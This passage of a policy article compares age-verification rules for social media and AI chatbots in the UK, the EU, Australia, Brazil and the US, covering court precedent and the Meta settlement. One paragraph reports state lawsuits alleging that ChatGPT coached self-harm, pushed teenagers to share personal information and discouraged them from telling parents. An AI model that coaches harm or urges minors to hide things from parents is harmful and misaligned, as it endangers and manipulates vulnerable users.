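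The UK government has published regulations to bar children under 16 from social media from 26 May 2027, with "highly effective age checks" (Smalley (2026), in *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media*). The regulations name platforms such as TikTok, Reddit and Discord. Unless the government extends them, a British 15-year-old will need to pass a strong age check to watch videos on TikTok but may only need to enter a birth date to talk to a romantic AI companion.

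### The European Union, Australia and Brazil

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act set five criteria for age-check methods: accuracy, reliability, robustness, non-intrusiveness and non-discrimination. The Commission considers self-declaration, such as typing in a birth date, unsuitable because it isn't accurate or robust enough, though few methods are less intrusive. It recommends age verification for platforms that sell alcohol or give access to pornography or gambling.

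The guidelines apply to online platforms, meaning services that spread their users' content to the public. They cover a chatbot built into a social network, but not a companion app where each user talks privately to software. Under the guidelines, platforms should not turn on built-in chatbots automatically for minors. Data protection law can fill part of the gap, as Italy's decision against Replika showed. The EU KIDS Act, if it passes, would apply age-check rules directly to AI services.

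Australia has gone further for AI companions. Since March 2026, codes that industry bodies drafted and eSafety registered have required services to keep under-18s away from pornography and material that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. The codes cover chatbots that can produce such material. A company can either check ages or stop its chatbot from producing the material, but a user's own statement of age doesn't count as an adequate check. Companies that break a registered code face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

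Brazil's Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, in force since March 2026, requires services that offer content or products barred to under-18s to use a reliable age check each time a user accesses them. Self-declaration is forbidden as a check. The statute applies to online services that minors are likely to use, which should include AI assistants, although legislators didn't write it with chatbots in mind. Checking on every access would catch a 12-year-old using a parent's signed-in laptop, but adults would have to prove their age repeatedly.

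### The constitutional question in the United States

The strongest precedent for compulsory age checks in the United States concerns pornography. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify that visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. Visitors can prove their age with government ID or with records such as mortgage or employment documents.

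Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six of the nine justices, reasoned that a state may keep minors from this material because they have no constitutional right to it, and that an age check is an ordinary way to do so. He noted that Texas also requires proof of age for alcohol, tobacco and tattoos. The Court considered the burden on adults incidental, so it applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law survives if it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The three dissenting justices wanted strict scrutiny, which would have required the state to show that no less restrictive rule would work.

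This reasoning is harder to apply to a general assistant, because most of what people ask it for is lawful for minors to read, including chemistry, history and advice about friends. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, and held that states have no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. Checking the age of everyone who opens an assistant would burden both adults' and minors' access to protected speech. EFF made this objection to the original GUARD Act, which would have required proof of age to use almost any chatbot. The committee's narrower version is easier to defend.

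New York requires an age check only for certain features, so people can use an assistant without proving their age. A court could uphold the check for sexually explicit material by following the Texas case. It would have more trouble upholding the check for opinions and flattery, which are not obscene. New York can answer that it is regulating a product's design, as a state might regulate a toy's, and that a chatbot's output may not be speech. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. New York's law has a severability clause, so if a court strikes out the ban on opinions, the rest can stand.

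### Lawsuits and the Meta settlement

State attorneys general can demand better age checks without a law that requires them. Their cases against technology companies rest mostly on consumer-protection law, which forbids deceptive and unfair conduct. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI on this basis. According to Gioino, Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others, and Arizona alleges that it pushes teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI says it already has protections for children and will keep improving the model. The allegations concern what ChatGPT did and how OpenAI described it, so a court could find against the company without ruling on its age checks.

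Such a case can still lead to detailed age-check requirements. The states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to hook young people, but ABC News reports that the age requirements in the resulting $18 billion settlement are at least as detailed as any others in it. Meta has a year to refine its approach and must use outside tools as well as its own. If it removes a user for being under 13, it must also check the ages of that user's friends. That could work well against a problem parents described to Ofcom, that children join because their friends already have.

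The settlement concerns Instagram and Facebook, but Meta AI takes its users' ages from those accounts, so better age data there should improve Meta AI's decisions too. Meta promised to delete identity documents within 30 days, but that would probably be too slow under New York's chatbot law, which requires immediate deletion.

### Why alcohol advertising kept the typed date

Alcohol companies in the United States face no comparable legal requirement for their brand websites. The typed date comes from the industry's own codes, and the FTC accepted it for ordinary visitors on privacy grounds. If a company breaks the spirits code, a review board can urge it to change its website and can publish the decision. New York's attorney general can ask a court to order a chatbot company that breaks the state's law to pay money and destroy an algorithm.

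Alcohol advertising also has a later safeguard, the seller's legal duty to check age, which an AI companion lacks.

In Australia, trade bodies wrote the industry codes for chatbots and pornography, much as American distillers and brewers wrote theirs, but the regulator could refuse to register the Australian codes and can now enforce them. The American alcohol associations never needed a regulator's approval for a date field, and the FTC had no registered code to enforce when it found that only four of 14 companies blocked a second attempt to enter a birth date.
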